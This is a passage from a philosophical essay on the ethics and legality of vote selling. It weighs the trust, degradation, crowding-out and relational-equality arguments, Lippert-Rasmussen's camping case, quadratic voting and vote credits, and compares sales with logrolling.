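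If the aunt shares the inheritance with her nephew, she may take her part of what it earns, but not the broker's $500. The pensioner likewise gains from the policy she votes for as one of the people it governs, whereas the tenant's $30 comes from the buyer and has nothing to do with how the county is run. So a democrat can reject Mill's demand for complete impartiality and still regard a sale as a breach of trust. Satz's remark that vote sellers trade something they do not fully own as individuals makes most sense in these terms.

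The argument will not persuade someone who denies that political power must be justified to the people under it. Most democrats accept this requirement, though they may not accept that it makes every voter a trustee.

### Freiman's reply

Freiman asks what else the state would have to forbid if it enforced a duty to vote for the common good.

If a vote is legitimate only after collective deliberation, the state could take the vote from citizens who do not deliberate. If a vote must serve the common good, the state could treat a farmer as a criminal for supporting the subsidies he receives. It could also exclude people from voting if they know too little to judge what the common good requires. Freiman quotes Estlund's example of a voter deciding whether to support a candidate who would move pension funds into private markets. The voter has to know how those markets are likely to perform and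 what else the change would do. An exam on such questions would probably disqualify many citizens, if not most.

Freiman thinks most democrats would reject these laws. Mill might have been less troubled, since he favoured giving extra votes to the educated. The reply is stronger against Satz, whose theory depends on equal citizenship.

One could answer that prosecuting the farmer would be intrusive and that an exam would humiliate those who failed, while a ban on vote sales does neither. Under this revised principle, the state could restrict votes that are likely to harm the common good, but only if it could do so without excessive intrusion, coercion or stigma, and without violating basic rights. Freiman tests this with a scheme he calls republican screening, in which the state imprisons and examines nobody but disregards votes for candidates and ballot measures that fall below some standard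 of the common good. He expects that many democrats would still be uneasy, and concludes that they cannot use the revised principle to defend a ban on vote sales.

Freiman also responds to two attempts to distinguish the cases. One is that screening insults the people whose candidates it rejects, but he thinks a ban on sales equally marks some uses of the vote as unworthy. The other is that people might not know whether their votes would count, but the state could publish a list of approved candidates. He accepts that if a candidate who favoured slavery or genocide were close to winning, the state could forbid people to vote for him, but he sees no evidence that vote markets would lead to anything as bad.

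### Identifying a sale without judging the voter

Freiman's examples require officials to judge matters that an election leaves to the voters. To screen candidates, the state has to decide which of them would serve the common good. To convict the farmer, a prosecutor would have to prove why he voted as he did. A vote seller can be convicted on proof that she took money in return for her vote, whatever the merits of her candidate or her opinion of him.

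An opponent of vote markets can therefore defend a narrower principle, that the state may protect the public trust with rules officials can apply without judging how people vote or why. This allows a ban on sales and rules out screening. But it would also allow a law requiring everyone to attend a two-hour debate before voting, since officials could enforce it with an attendance list. Such a law would keep many people from the polls, including those who work long shifts. So the principle must also require that the rules leave everyone with a vote and a free choice of candidates, as a ban on sales does.

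Freiman writes that screening candidates and banning vote sales both stop some citizens from using their votes as they prefer. That is true, but screening limits whom they can vote for, whereas a ban denies them a payment. He also suggests that screening requires citizens to surrender their judgement. A ban does not, and a seller who votes against her own opinion surrenders her judgement to the buyer.

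This seems to defeat the screening example, though it does not explain why the state should punish the tenant and leave the selfish farmer alone. Part of the explanation is that laws often rely on signs that officials can check. Drink-driving laws set a blood alcohol limit, for example, although tired drivers are dangerous too. A sale is a fairly good sign that a vote is being misused, because a buyer has little reason to pay people who would have voted for his candidate anyway. He can also buy a thousand votes, whereas the farmer can misuse only his own. But the ban would also catch the tenant who sold her vote to the candidate she thought best, and a defender of vote markets could reasonably ask how common such sellers would be.

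### Moral criticism and criminal law

In his lectures, Sandel asks only what is wrong to sell, not what the law should forbid, so Freiman's reply doesn't affect Sandel's claim. Freiman is responding to Satz's further claim that there is a reason to prohibit vote trading, and the narrower principle gives her a way to defend it.

Mill wrote that electors are "free to vote as they like" and relied on publicity and shame to restrain selfish voting, but he wanted the law to restrain vote buying. He would have limited each candidate's own spending to about £50 or £100 and required new members of Parliament to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had kept to the limit. He directed these rules at candidates because he thought voters took their moral standards from them. He reasoned that a man who sees rich gentlemen competing to spend money on a seat will conclude that they expect to gain by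 it, and will feel less obligation himself.

The trust argument justifies moral criticism of most vote sellers. It also gives courts a good reason not to enforce vote sales, because enforcing them would help a trustee break her trust. Criminal penalties need further justification, because the law leaves many breaches of trust to conscience, including most of those that voters commit. The case for punishing a buyer, who may have paid a thousand people to misuse their power, is stronger than the case for punishing a tenant who misused one vote in 11,000.

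## The vote degraded by sale: commodification and meaning

According to the trust argument, a vote seller does wrong by misusing a power she holds for other people. Suppose everyone in Dodge County agreed to let one another sell. A seller would no longer be betraying anyone, yet many people would still dislike seeing the day's price for votes chalked up outside the grocery store. They might say that a vote isn't the sort of thing that should have a price. This is the objection from degradation, according to which people who buy and sell a good treat it as worth less than it is, or as the wrong kind of thing.

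### Different goods, different ways of valuing them

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed a theory behind this idea in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argues that people value things in different ways. They use a hammer, admire a painting, love a child and respect a colleague, and each way of valuing has its own standards for what to feel, what to consider and how to act. A man who weighed the cost of petrol before deciding whether to visit his dying mother would be applying the wrong standards to her, even if he then went.

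Anderson adds that people can value many goods properly only in a suitable social setting, which a market may damage. The philosopher Luke Semrau explains in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (2017) how she argues from this claim to legal restrictions. She holds that people are freer when they have significant opportunities to value different goods in different ways, so the state has a case for restricting a market that removes those opportunities. Defenders of vote sales appeal to the seller's freedom, but on this view freedom can also count against the sale.

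On her account, something becomes a commodity when "exclusively market norms" govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it, so payment alone does not make it one. A salaried teacher may still teach by the standards of good teaching. The theory therefore need not condemn a well-informed citizen who accepts $30 to go to the polls and vote her conscience, because she may still treat her vote as a citizen should. A seller who would have switched candidates for another $5, by contrast, is treating her vote as a commodity.

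In *Market-Inalienability* (1987), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin calls goods market-inalienable if people may give them away but should not sell them. Voting as someone else asks fits this description, but handing over the ballot does not, since nobody may give a ballot away either. Satz supports her own claim about the ownership of votes by citing Radin's remark that voting relates to the normative life of a democratic community.

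Like Satz, Radin saw that a ban can backfire, a problem she called the double bind. She observed that banning prostitution may keep women in circumstances they consider worse than selling sex. Semrau generalises the point. Even if every sale in a market is bad, that alone does not justify closing the market, because the results of allowing it must be compared with the best available results of not allowing it. He complains that neither side has made this comparison. It should be easier for opponents of vote markets, since a tenant who cannot sell her vote loses $30, not her living, but they still have to count secret sales under a ban.

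Sandel says several markets express the wrong way of valuing a good, and his best-known example is an auction of children for adoption. In *Can't Buy Me Love*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks points to a difficulty that Sandel himself raised. A critic has to show what the right attitude to something is before showing that a market expresses the wrong one. If convention determines the right attitude, the answer will change when convention does, but if the nature of the good determines it, the critic needs a theory of, say, the nature of kidneys that few people will accept. Votes are an easier case than kidneys because people set up elections for a purpose, and Sandel can say that the right attitude is the one that serves it. But he describes that purpose as a public responsibility, so it is unclear what degradation adds to the trust argument.

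### The symbolic objection and the reply to it

People who say that sales degrade the vote may be making any of three complaints. One is that buyer and seller show disrespect for the vote, or for the citizens who share the right to it. Another is that sales change what voting means for everyone, including people who never sell. The third is that sales make citizens care less about public affairs. A single secret sale could be disrespectful, but it could hardly change what voting means in a whole county or make people there less interested in politics.

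In *Markets Without Symbolic Limits* (2015), Brennan and Jaworski argue against the complaint about disrespect. They call it a semiotic objection because it concerns what a sale communicates. An objection counts as semiotic only if it does not depend on another objection. Someone who finds sweatshops disrespectful because they exploit people is really objecting to the exploitation.

Brennan and Jaworski reply that the meaning of money is a convention. Herodotus describes how the Greeks, who burned their dead, and the Callatians, who ate theirs, were horrified by each other's practice. Both were trying to honour the dead, and on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians Brennan and Jaworski suggest that asking which practice was correct is a bit like asking whether English or French is the correct language. The meaning of money varies in the same way. Among the Merina of Madagascar, they report,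 a husband ought to pay his wife after sex, and it is disrespectful if he doesn't.

They then argue that people should revise a convention when it does too much harm. About 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney when they wrote, and the belief that selling one is degrading was an obstacle to a market that could have supplied them. They conclude that Americans should stop seeing the sale as degrading. By the same reasoning, nothing about a ballot or a banknote makes Mary's $100 deal an insult to her fellow citizens. Many Americans already accept that a campaign may pay people to collect signatures for a petition, and they could come to accept her deal too.

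The kidney example gets much of its force from the lives at stake, and the convention against selling votes does no comparable harm. It denies the tenant $30 and denies a passionate minority one possible way of outbidding a lukewarm majority. Brennan and Jaworski can answer that even a small gain is reason enough to revise a convention that has nothing else in its favour. But that reply works only against critics who have no other objection to vote markets, and hardly any opponent is in that position, since the convention also discourages sales that let rich buyers collect power.

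### Attempts to rescue the objection

Sparks looks for a meaning in buying and selling that no convention could change. He argues that a buyer always expresses a preference for what he buys over close alternatives he could have had. Some goods also change when sold, because the unsold version is a response to reasons. Nobody can admire a man merely because he paid for admiration. Likewise, a politician who buys a majority gets the votes without the approval, and if she does so repeatedly, one may ask whether she cares about approval at all. Selling a vote also uses it up. Brennan and Jaworski sold some of the acknowledgements in their book and still thanked some of the same people without payment, but a voter who has sold her vote has no other vote to give.

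The politician could say that she does care about approval but can't be sure of getting enough of it to win. Sparks accepts this, but argues that by allowing the market, citizens together show too little regard for approval, even if no particular buyer does. He thinks this is true even when the buyer and seller both have good reason to believe in the candidate. That is the only case of paying for a particular vote in which Brennan sees nothing wrong.

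This argument needs a closer connection between votes and approval than there is. Many unpaid voters choose the lesser evil or vote as their parents did. The tenant who argued with her neighbours for weeks and then took $30 may approve of her candidate more warmly than these voters approve of theirs. Sparks could say that a market would loosen the connection further, but that is a prediction about the market's effects. His comparison also depends on effects. He says that a man who tosses a bowling ball out of a fourth-floor window shows disregard for the pedestrians below even if he hits nobody. That is right, but only because falling bowling balls are dangerous. Likewise, allowing vote sales shows disregard for approval only if sales tend to make approval harder to give or to recognise.

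Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees with Brennan and Jaworski that what a sale symbolizes is an accident of culture and no reason to condemn it. But he argues that an action can embody an attitude without symbolizing it. A son who tells a cruel joke at his mother's expense treats her with disrespect, even in a culture that admires such jokes as a sign of strength. Buying a child at auction might likewise treat the child as something with a price, whatever people took the purchase to mean. Brennan and Jaworski reply in *Dr. Seuss vs Daniel Layman* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016) that they cannot see how this differs from the objections they have already answered.

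The cruel joke shows that there is a difference, but it doesn't settle whether selling a vote is like the joke. Layman does not discuss votes or claim that any particular objection of this kind succeeds. A critic would have to say what attitude a voter should take to her vote and how selling it departs from that attitude. It isn't enough to say that a vote is worth more than $30. The philosopher Julian Jonker (2026) points out in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets* that a painter who sells a picture she worked on for years need not think the money makes up for what the picture means to her. She may just need the money more at the moment. A tenant with rent due could say the same of her vote. A critic who says instead that a voter should consider only the public good is making the trust argument again.

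Jonker first presented critics of markets with a dilemma in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of "Meaning"* (2019). Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, but it can also mean that there will be war tomorrow, if people use it as a signal. If selling a vote means contempt for democracy in the way that smoke means fire, the sale is a symptom. The real complaint is then about the contempt, which some sellers may not feel and which the state might reduce without a ban. If the sale means contempt only by convention, people could change the convention, and whether they should depends on how much of a burden the change would be. In both cases the critic needs facts about sellers or society, and cannot prove her point by thinking about the nature of a sale.

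Jonker thinks many of the critics' concerns are plausible once they no longer rest on what markets express. Satz once called prostitution a "theatre of inequality", and Jonker answers that the trouble with it is the actual inequality. Likewise, if developers buy up the votes of a county's tenants, the tenants' loss of power matters more than what the purchase symbolizes. Jonker also warns that describing trade as a kind of expression makes it easier for others to defend it as free speech. This applies to vote buying, since a buyer would benefit if a court treated his payments as political speech.

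### What voting means to people who never sell

In *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets*, Dick (2018) thinks that Brennan and Jaworski argue against the wrong objections. The most convincing ones, he thinks, are "impure" objections, in which the message a market sends causes or involves some further wrong. An objection of this kind to vote markets would start with the citizens who do not sell their votes.

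The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that if people could freely trade votes, they would think differently about what voting is for, and that this would corrode politics. Radin had already considered how such a change might spread. Under the domino theory, once some people sell a good, others can no longer see their own as having no price. A Dodge County resident who votes without being paid might start to feel that she is turning down $30 each time, which could make her resentful or proud.

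Maguire and Brown (2019), in *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion*, worry that payment makes it harder for people to show one another what they feel. In an example that Jonker takes from them, a rich man's daughter pays people to attend his funeral, and the guests who came because they were grieving can no longer prove it. Jonker replies that a market in mourning might do less damage than this one case suggests. The market might stay small, or people might easily tell paid mourners from the rest. Families might also hire independent hosts who had no reason to pay mourners.

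Votes would do worse on these tests than funerals. Paid and unpaid ballots look the same in the count, and the secret ballot stops a voter from proving that nobody paid for hers. If a commissioner wins by 31 votes in a county where everyone knows that votes are for sale, his honest supporters cannot show that he won fairly, and the losing side has less reason to accept him. Even voters who took no money have lost something. This complaint relies only on the fact that citizens use election results to find out what their neighbours want, so it does not depend on the dignity of votes.

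A defender can reply that a ban makes this worse. The county could put legal sales on a public register and announce, for example, that the winner received 5,500 votes and had paid for 400 of them. Under a ban nobody knows how many votes were bought. The register would work as long as buyers reported their purchases honestly, but it would end the secrecy of any vote sold. The reply also concedes to the critics that bought votes differ in meaning from the others, since otherwise there would be no point in counting them separately.

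The register would not prevent a general change of attitude of the kind Sunstein predicted. Agmon's distinction between a single sale and a market matters here. The philosopher David Rondel, who defends symbolic objections, complains that Brennan and Jaworski define markets too broadly and run together different senses of "commodification". Mary's private deal with Natalie might not change how anyone else thinks of voting, but a going rate for votes, printed in the newspaper every autumn, might. This is a question about psychology, and the best evidence comes from cases in which people began to be paid for something they used to do out of duty.

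### Does payment drive out civic motives?

Sunstein and the law professor Pamela Karlan both feared that citizens who could sell their votes would take less interest in public affairs. Somebody who expects to sell has little reason to read about the candidates, and after a few elections she may stop thinking of her county's problems as her own. But people who don't care about politics are also the most likely to sell, so a survey that found sellers badly informed would not show that selling was the cause.

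Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases in which payment weakens the motive people had for doing something unpaid. The best-known example comes from Wolfenschiessen, a village in central Switzerland that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Asked whether they would accept the site at a town meeting, 50.8 per cent said yes. The economists then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had also decided to compensate every resident, with sums between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year. Support fell to 24.6 per cent. A higher offer to those who had refused changed only one person's mind.

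Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and that the money undermined this motive. Residents might instead have taken a large payment as a sign of great danger, but the two economists checked for this and found little evidence. The offers were hypothetical, however, and the residents heard the unpaid version first, so some may have wanted to show the interviewer that they couldn't be bribed.

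The Swiss survey resembles vote buying because residents were saying how they would decide at a town meeting, and the second question offered each of them money if the site went ahead. Dal Bó's voters accept a similar offer, but many of the Swiss residents did not. The survey therefore supports the critics' claim that payment can disturb a civic motive, but it also suggests that some communities would be hard to buy. It doesn't show whether the residents would still have refused after twenty years of legal vote sales.

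Brennan and Jaworski dispute the usual interpretation of another famous case. Day-care centres in Haifa began charging parents a small fee for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. Sandel argues that parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. Brennan and Jaworski suggest that parents may have inferred from the low fee that lateness had never caused much trouble. In the original study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the charge, which fits both explanations.

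But Brennan and Jaworski's preferred explanation does little to help defenders of vote markets. If people learn from prices, a resident who sees votes selling for $30 may conclude that hers is worth little and stop voting.

Crowding out is common but far from universal. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) and found that payment sometimes weakens people's concern for others and, more rarely, strengthens it. Brennan and Jaworski also cite research by Herbert Gintis and others in which people from market societies were generally more fair, trusting and honest than people from socialist or traditional ones. This is good evidence against the idea that trade as such makes people selfish, but much weaker evidence about the effects of selling votes, because today's market societies generally forbid it.

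The few studies of payment and voting mostly deal with turnout. In *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2018), Victoria Shineman reports that San Francisco residents she offered $25 to vote in the city's 2011 election learned more about it than residents who had no such offer. The payment seems to have given them a reason to look into the choices. A buyer who tells people how to vote removes that reason, so the result supports Brennan's idea of paying citizens to vote their conscience but gives little support to ordinary vote sales.

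In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007), Patricia Funk studied Swiss cantons that had once fined people a token sum for not voting. She found that turnout fell when cantons abolished the duty, although the fines had been too small to be a financial deterrent. Citizens apparently cared that the law made voting a duty, and they might also notice if it began to treat votes as goods for sale. However, a law that requires people to vote is different from one that stops them selling their votes, and people who stay at home on election day may still follow politics closely. To measure the effect that Sunstein and Karlan feared, researchers would need a legal vote market that had run for several elections, and no modern democracy has had one.

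## Why a vote sale may wrong other voters even among equals in wealth

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a vote sale can wrong a fellow citizen even if payment doesn't weaken anyone's interest in politics and the buyer is no richer than anyone else. He starts from relational equality, the ideal that citizens relate to one another as equals, with none ranked above or ruled by others. His argument might supply what was missing from Satz's claim that a vote market would distort the norm of one person, one vote even among well-informed people with equal market power.

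### The camping trip

In a case he calls Food, three people named Seller, Upright and Buyer are stuck in the wilderness until the end of the summer. They have materials for only one set of tools, either fishing rods or bows and arrows. Seller and Upright prefer the rods, and Buyer prefers the bows. They agree to decide by majority vote, and one of the winners will enforce the result with the only gun in the camp. Buyer expects to lose, so he offers Seller a small sum to vote for bows. Seller would rather have bows and the money than rods and no money, so he accepts, and bows win by two votes to one.

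Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this vote gives Upright no duty to accept the result and the others no right to force it on him. This is puzzling at first, because Upright agreed to the vote and everyone cast exactly one ballot.

The explanation starts from two rankings a voter can make, one of the collective decisions on offer, here rods or bows, and one of the actions open to him. Once Buyer has made his offer, Seller can vote for rods unpaid, vote for bows unpaid, or vote for bows and be paid. Seller prefers rods as the group's decision, but among his own actions he most prefers the paid vote for bows, and he votes on that second ranking. Similarly, in Britain's 2016 referendum, a woman who wanted to stay in the European Union might have most preferred, among her own options, to vote to leave and collect £100. She could then have said honestly that she had voted to leave and would much rather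 the country stayed.

The ranking a vote is based on matters, whether or not the vote goes to the voter's favourite. A man who supports a small party but votes for a larger one to keep out a candidate he fears is still acting on his ranking of the possible results.

The campers disagreed about which tools to make and voted to settle the matter fairly. Seller, however, voted for the sake of a payment, which the group was not voting on and which gave it no reason to eat meat instead of fish. Upright can therefore complain that the other two used their equal say for private gain and now want him to obey the result.

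Lippert-Rasmussen also faults Buyer's attitude to Seller. Buyer takes Seller's opinion into account, since otherwise he would have no reason to pay, but only as something that affects what he must offer. Lippert-Rasmussen compares him to a man who has broken a promise to a colleague and, noticing that she is angry, avoids asking her for favours instead of seeing that she has a point and apologising. Jonker's reply to objections about what a sale expresses applies to this part of the argument, because some buyers may respect the seller's opinion and feel ashamed of what they are doing. Upright's complaint holds whatever Buyer feels, since two of the three campers thought the group should make rods.

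### How the argument differs from the earlier ones

The objections from wealth, trust and meaning need not apply to Food. Seller may be richer than Upright, and Buyer poorer. Buyer may believe that bows would be best for all three, and the campers may still think as highly of voting as before.

The trust argument, at least in Mill's version, sets a stricter standard for voters than Lippert-Rasmussen does. Mill would criticise Upright for voting for rods merely because he likes fish. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's objection, voters may rank the decisions as selfishly as they please, provided they vote on that ranking. A farmer who votes for his own subsidies meets this condition. Freiman's examples of exams and screened candidates have less force against this objection, because nobody has to decide what the common good requires. The objection is also compatible with paying people to turn out, if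 they choose the candidate themselves.

It also gives critics a better answer to Sandel's point about persuasion. If Buyer had instead convinced Seller that the lake was nearly empty of fish, Upright would have lost by the same margin and eaten the same meat, but Seller's vote would have reflected what he thought the group should do. Everyone who agrees to vote accepts the risk that others will be persuaded to vote against them.

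The argument is weaker against indifferent sellers. The Dodge County resident who did not care who won had no preference among the candidates to vote against. Lippert-Rasmussen could say that she still voted as she did because of the $30 and not because of any view about the county. But someone with no opinion who votes as her sister suggests also lacks such a view, and few people think she wrongs her neighbours.

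The Food case is also unusual because a single bought vote changes the result. Lippert-Rasmussen chose a small group partly because the unfairness is easier to see there. If a commissioner won by 3,000 votes and had paid for forty of them, hardly anyone would say that the losers could ignore his decisions. In large elections the objection has to be one of degree. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this, saying that vote buying reduces how much democratic decisions contribute to relations between equals. That is a good reason to worry about a legal market with many sales, but a weak reason to treat every election with a bought vote as void.

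### Equal in what respect?

The argument builds on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's justification of democracy. Kolodny holds that people have reason to avoid relations of superiority and inferiority even when these cause no further harm. Because governments back political decisions with force, equal opportunity to influence those decisions is an important part of living as equals. But a vote market could preserve equal opportunity if everyone had the same means to buy and sell. Kolodny still finds such a market inappropriate and suspects the reason has nothing to do with equality.

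Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that equality does supply the reason, once we ask in what respect citizens should be equals. It doesn't matter if they are unequal at Scrabble, but in politics, he says, they should relate as equals as people with views about what to decide together. Traders with equal budgets do not treat one another as inferiors, but relating as equals takes more than that. Two people who are unsure whether all human beings have equal worth might avoid slighting each other, just in case, but neither would stand up for the other's equality.

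A defender of vote markets can ask why citizens should not instead respect one another as owners of votes. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people's property-related interests in a decision vary, partly because some will live with it for longer than others. If those interests were what mattered, an old person's vote should apparently count for less than a young person's. By contrast, almost anyone can hold a view about what the group should do. This does not quite answer the defender, who wants people respected as owners of one vote each, since everyone's share is then equal. So whether Food persuades someone depends on whether she already thinks that a vote should express an opinion. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he has little to say to readers who see nothing wrong with the sale.

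### If everyone agreed to a market

The most powerful of the six challenges Lippert-Rasmussen answers is that everyone might have agreed to the market. If all three campers had agreed, before the vote on tools, that votes could be bought and that each had the same chance to buy, Upright would seem to have no complaint. He calls this challenge powerful, provided that people understand what they are agreeing to and how it is likely to turn out. The challenge also suggests a rival explanation of Food, in which Buyer's wrong was breaking an unspoken understanding that nobody would pay for votes.

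He responds by asking how the campers decided to allow sales. If votes were for sale during that decision, Upright could reject it for the same reason as before. If they were not, the market gets its authority from a vote without sales. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that a group that forbids vote sales by an ordinary vote binds members who wanted to allow them, whereas a decision made with bought votes binds only people who had accepted the practice.

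The point about authority isn't enough to establish his conclusion. If a council votes to settle a tied question by tossing a coin, the toss has authority, even though that authority comes from the vote. Similarly, an ordinary vote may have to come first, but it could still set up a market that wrongs nobody. Defenders of vote markets would also dispute the asymmetry, with the same reply about majorities that they gave to the trust argument. If nine in ten residents of Dodge County voted to legalise sales, the question would be whether they could give up the remaining tenth's claim to an election in which votes express views.

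No real county would vote unanimously for a vote market, and new voters come of age every year. Lippert-Rasmussen is also drawn to the idea that consent to such a market, like consent to sex, can be withdrawn at any time, in which case a single resident who changed her mind could undermine the market. So the challenge may show that vote sales are not necessarily wrong, but it gives little support for legalising them.

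### Vote credits

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts one scheme in which people spend money to get their way. The campers have many decisions to make, and each has the same amount of money, which is in effect a set of vote credits because it can be used only for voting. Whichever option attracts the most money wins. Nobody has a reason to back an option she ranks lower, because she cannot spend what she saves on anything else.

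Credit systems vary in how they turn points into votes. Under storable votes, which Casella proposed, a voter can abstain on a question she cares little about and save her vote for one she cares about more. Under quadratic voting, one vote on an issue costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine. A tenant with ten credits could buy three votes on an eviction law and one on library hours. A property developer with ten credits would have the same options, however rich he was.

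Under the quadratic rule, each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so that a ballot shows how strongly a voter cares. If every vote took one credit, she would often do best to put all ten on the issue she cared about most, and her ballot would not show whether she cared about it slightly more than the others or vastly more. Under the quadratic rule, the second vote takes three extra credits, the third five and the fourth seven, and she stops when another vote is no longer worth the credits. If she cares twice as much about evictions as about libraries, she ends up with about twice as many votes on evictions, after rounding.

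### The version with money

Quadratic voting began as a scheme for buying votes with dollars. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) proposed letting everyone buy as many votes as they liked, for a total price in dollars equal to the square of the number bought. The state would then divide the money equally among all voters. In a town of 1,000 voters that collected $10,000, everyone would get $10 back, and a voter who had spent $9 on three votes would come out $1 ahead.

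Like Freiman, Posner and Weyl wanted to solve the problem of intensity, but they reject an ordinary market in votes. Suppose that a woman would gain $1,000 from a project, that each of 21 men would lose $50, and that each vote costs $1 and changes the chance of success by one percentage point. A vote is worth $10 to her and only 50 cents to each man, so she buys many and they buy none, although their combined loss of $1,050 would exceed her gain. If the total price in dollars is instead the square of the number of votes bought, and people can buy fractions of a vote, she buys five votes for $25. Each man buys a quarter of a vote for about six cents, so together the men have five and a quarter votes and defeat the project.

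Buyers can still turn wealth into power under this scheme. Posner and Weyl reply that the rich are often on both sides of a question, and that one rich person would have to spend more than $1 million to outvote a thousand poor people who had spent $1 each. The second point holds only for someone acting alone, since 101 people could outvote the thousand by buying ten votes each, for $100 per person.

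In *Impartiality and democracy*, Matthew Jeffers quotes a deeper objection from Laurence and Sher, two critics of quadratic voting. As with Freiman's market, what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care, and squaring the price does not change this. If each developer in Dodge County would pay a hundred times as much as each tenant for something that mattered equally to both, eleven developers would outvote a thousand tenants.

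Posner and Weyl run into this difficulty in their main example, Proposition 8, the ballot measure by which California banned same-sex marriage in 2008. They estimate that under their scheme its opponents would have outvoted its supporters by almost two to one, but concede that the ban could still have passed if gay and lesbian voters had been too few or too poor. They answer that rights always depend on political support. Equal credits would at least stop a couple's right to marry from depending on their savings, though the right would still depend on how many voters supported it.

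According to an abstract on Election Law Blog, the original proposal allowed literal vote buying, but in their later book, *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl give every voter the same number of credits.

### What credits lose

Jeffers argues that credits avoid both standard objections to vote selling. The rich cannot buy influence from the poor, because nobody can exchange credits for cash. A voter who gives up some influence over one public question gets more influence over another, not private gain.

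This assumes nobody cheats. A developer could still pay tenants to spend their credits as he wished, and the quadratic rule would give him more reason to do so. With his own 100 credits he could cast only ten votes on a single issue, whereas a hundred people spending one credit each would cast a hundred. A state that used vote credits would therefore need its ban on vote selling at least as much as before.

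Jeffers's own objection concerns impartial voters. Suppose one of ten measures on a ballot would tax electronic cigarettes to pay for health programmes. Smokers, sellers, parents of teenagers and health campaigners have a material or ideological stake in it. Most voters do not, but they know something about smoking from relatives, friends and bars, and they can weigh the tax without wanting a particular answer. With one vote on each measure, they give up nothing by voting on the tax. With ten credits to spread over the ballot, they would have to use a credit they could put towards something that affects them more, so many of them will skip the tax and leave the decision to people with a stake.

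He expects three losses from this:

- **Diffuse costs:** a measure that gives a few people large benefits and costs everyone else a little, as a law that tolerates pollution might, would pass more easily.
- **People without a vote:** children, foreigners, prisoners and future generations have to appeal to the conscience of voters who have nothing to gain by ignoring them.
- **Moderation:** people who draft measures would have less need to win over the undecided and could write more extreme ones.

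Jeffers admits that these are predictions and that disinterested voters may know too little to do much good. Groups with strong convictions, such as animal-rights campaigners, might also use credits to protect those who cannot vote. He thinks credits probably improve decisions when nearly everyone affected can vote and the burdens do not spread widely.

His example also exaggerates the problem for quadratic voting, because he supposes that every credit buys one vote, so giving up a vote on a favourite issue buys only one vote elsewhere. Under the quadratic rule, a voter who cuts her votes on her favourite issue from three to two frees five credits, enough for one vote on each of five other measures. Disinterested voters would still count for less than they do now, but they would have less reason to abstain.

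### Which objections are about money

The camping trip, the scheme with dollars and the scheme with credits separate objections that usually appear together.

| Objection | Vote sale among equals in wealth | Quadratic voting with money | Vote credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny of wealth | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Relational equality | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
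| Public trust | Applies | Applies in part | Applies in part |
| Degradation | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |

Unlike the objection from relational equality, the tyranny of wealth objection depends on unequal wealth. Under Posner and Weyl's original scheme, voters pay for influence but nobody pays them to change sides. A tenant gets the same refund whichever side she backs, so she has no reason to vote against her own view. The rich might rule her, but she would still vote for what she thought the county should do. In Food, by contrast, the sale is wrong because of Seller's reason for voting, even if nobody is rich.

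The duty to vote for the common good has little to do with money, because Jeffers's voters can neglect it while spending free points on what benefits them. The trust argument also holds that a trustee may not take payment for using her power as someone else wishes, but this does not apply to credits, because nobody pays her. It is less clear whether the degradation argument applies. A vote that costs four credits has a price of a sort, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding that insulting, so critics who speak of degradation may be objecting to the exchange of votes for private goods rather than to prices as such.

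The payment in Food need not be money either; Buyer could have offered to wash the dishes all summer. Lippert-Rasmussen considers a Seller who votes for bows to win the approval of Buyer, whom he admires, and grants that this may be morally no different from voting for cash. He would still treat the cases differently in law, because a ban on voting for approval would be intrusive and hard to enforce, and such votes are less likely to affect results. He thinks a small fine might be appropriate if enforcement were fair and cost nothing. On his view, money matters to the ban mainly for practical reasons, since a buyer can offer it to thousands of strangers and a court can prove that he paid.

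## How vote selling compares with swaps, promises and bribed jurors

Democracies already tolerate some deals in which people get something other than cash for their votes. Legislators trade votes with one another, citizens in different districts agree to vote for each other's candidates, and politicians promise subsidies to farmers whose support they want. Defenders of vote markets argue that anyone who accepts these deals should accept cash sales too. Critics point out that a juror may vote to acquit but may not take $500 to do so. These comparisons bear on Brennan and Jaworski's claim that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money.

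### Legislators who trade votes

In logrolling, one legislator votes for a colleague's bill in return for the colleague's vote on hers. Freiman considers this equivalent to buying and selling votes. He argues that money only makes it easier to trade other things, and that barter and payment have no basic moral difference. He acknowledges that the legal status of logrolling is unclear, but prosecutors rarely act even when a trade is public.

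Logrolling can hurt outsiders in the same way as a vote sale. Suppose Andy, Ben and Carl, from Mankiw's example, vote on two projects, each of which costs $9 and requires a $3 tax from each man. One is worth $8 to Andy and the other is worth $8 to Ben, and neither is worth anything to anyone else. Both projects fail if each man votes for his own interest, but both pass if Andy and Ben trade votes. Andy and Ben then each gain $2 and Carl loses $6, although nobody has paid for a vote. Anyone who objected to the original sale only because of Carl's loss would have to object to this trade too.

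A legislator who swaps votes gets only a vote on another public question, which she cannot spend on a boat. Money can buy almost anything, so a legislator who sells her vote for cash turns public power into private goods. A senator who trades votes with a colleague faces little legal risk, but if she took $10,000 for the same vote she would be taking a bribe. This difference is hard to justify if money only makes trade easier. The closest monetary equivalent of logrolling would be a currency that legislators could spend only on votes, a kind of vote credit.

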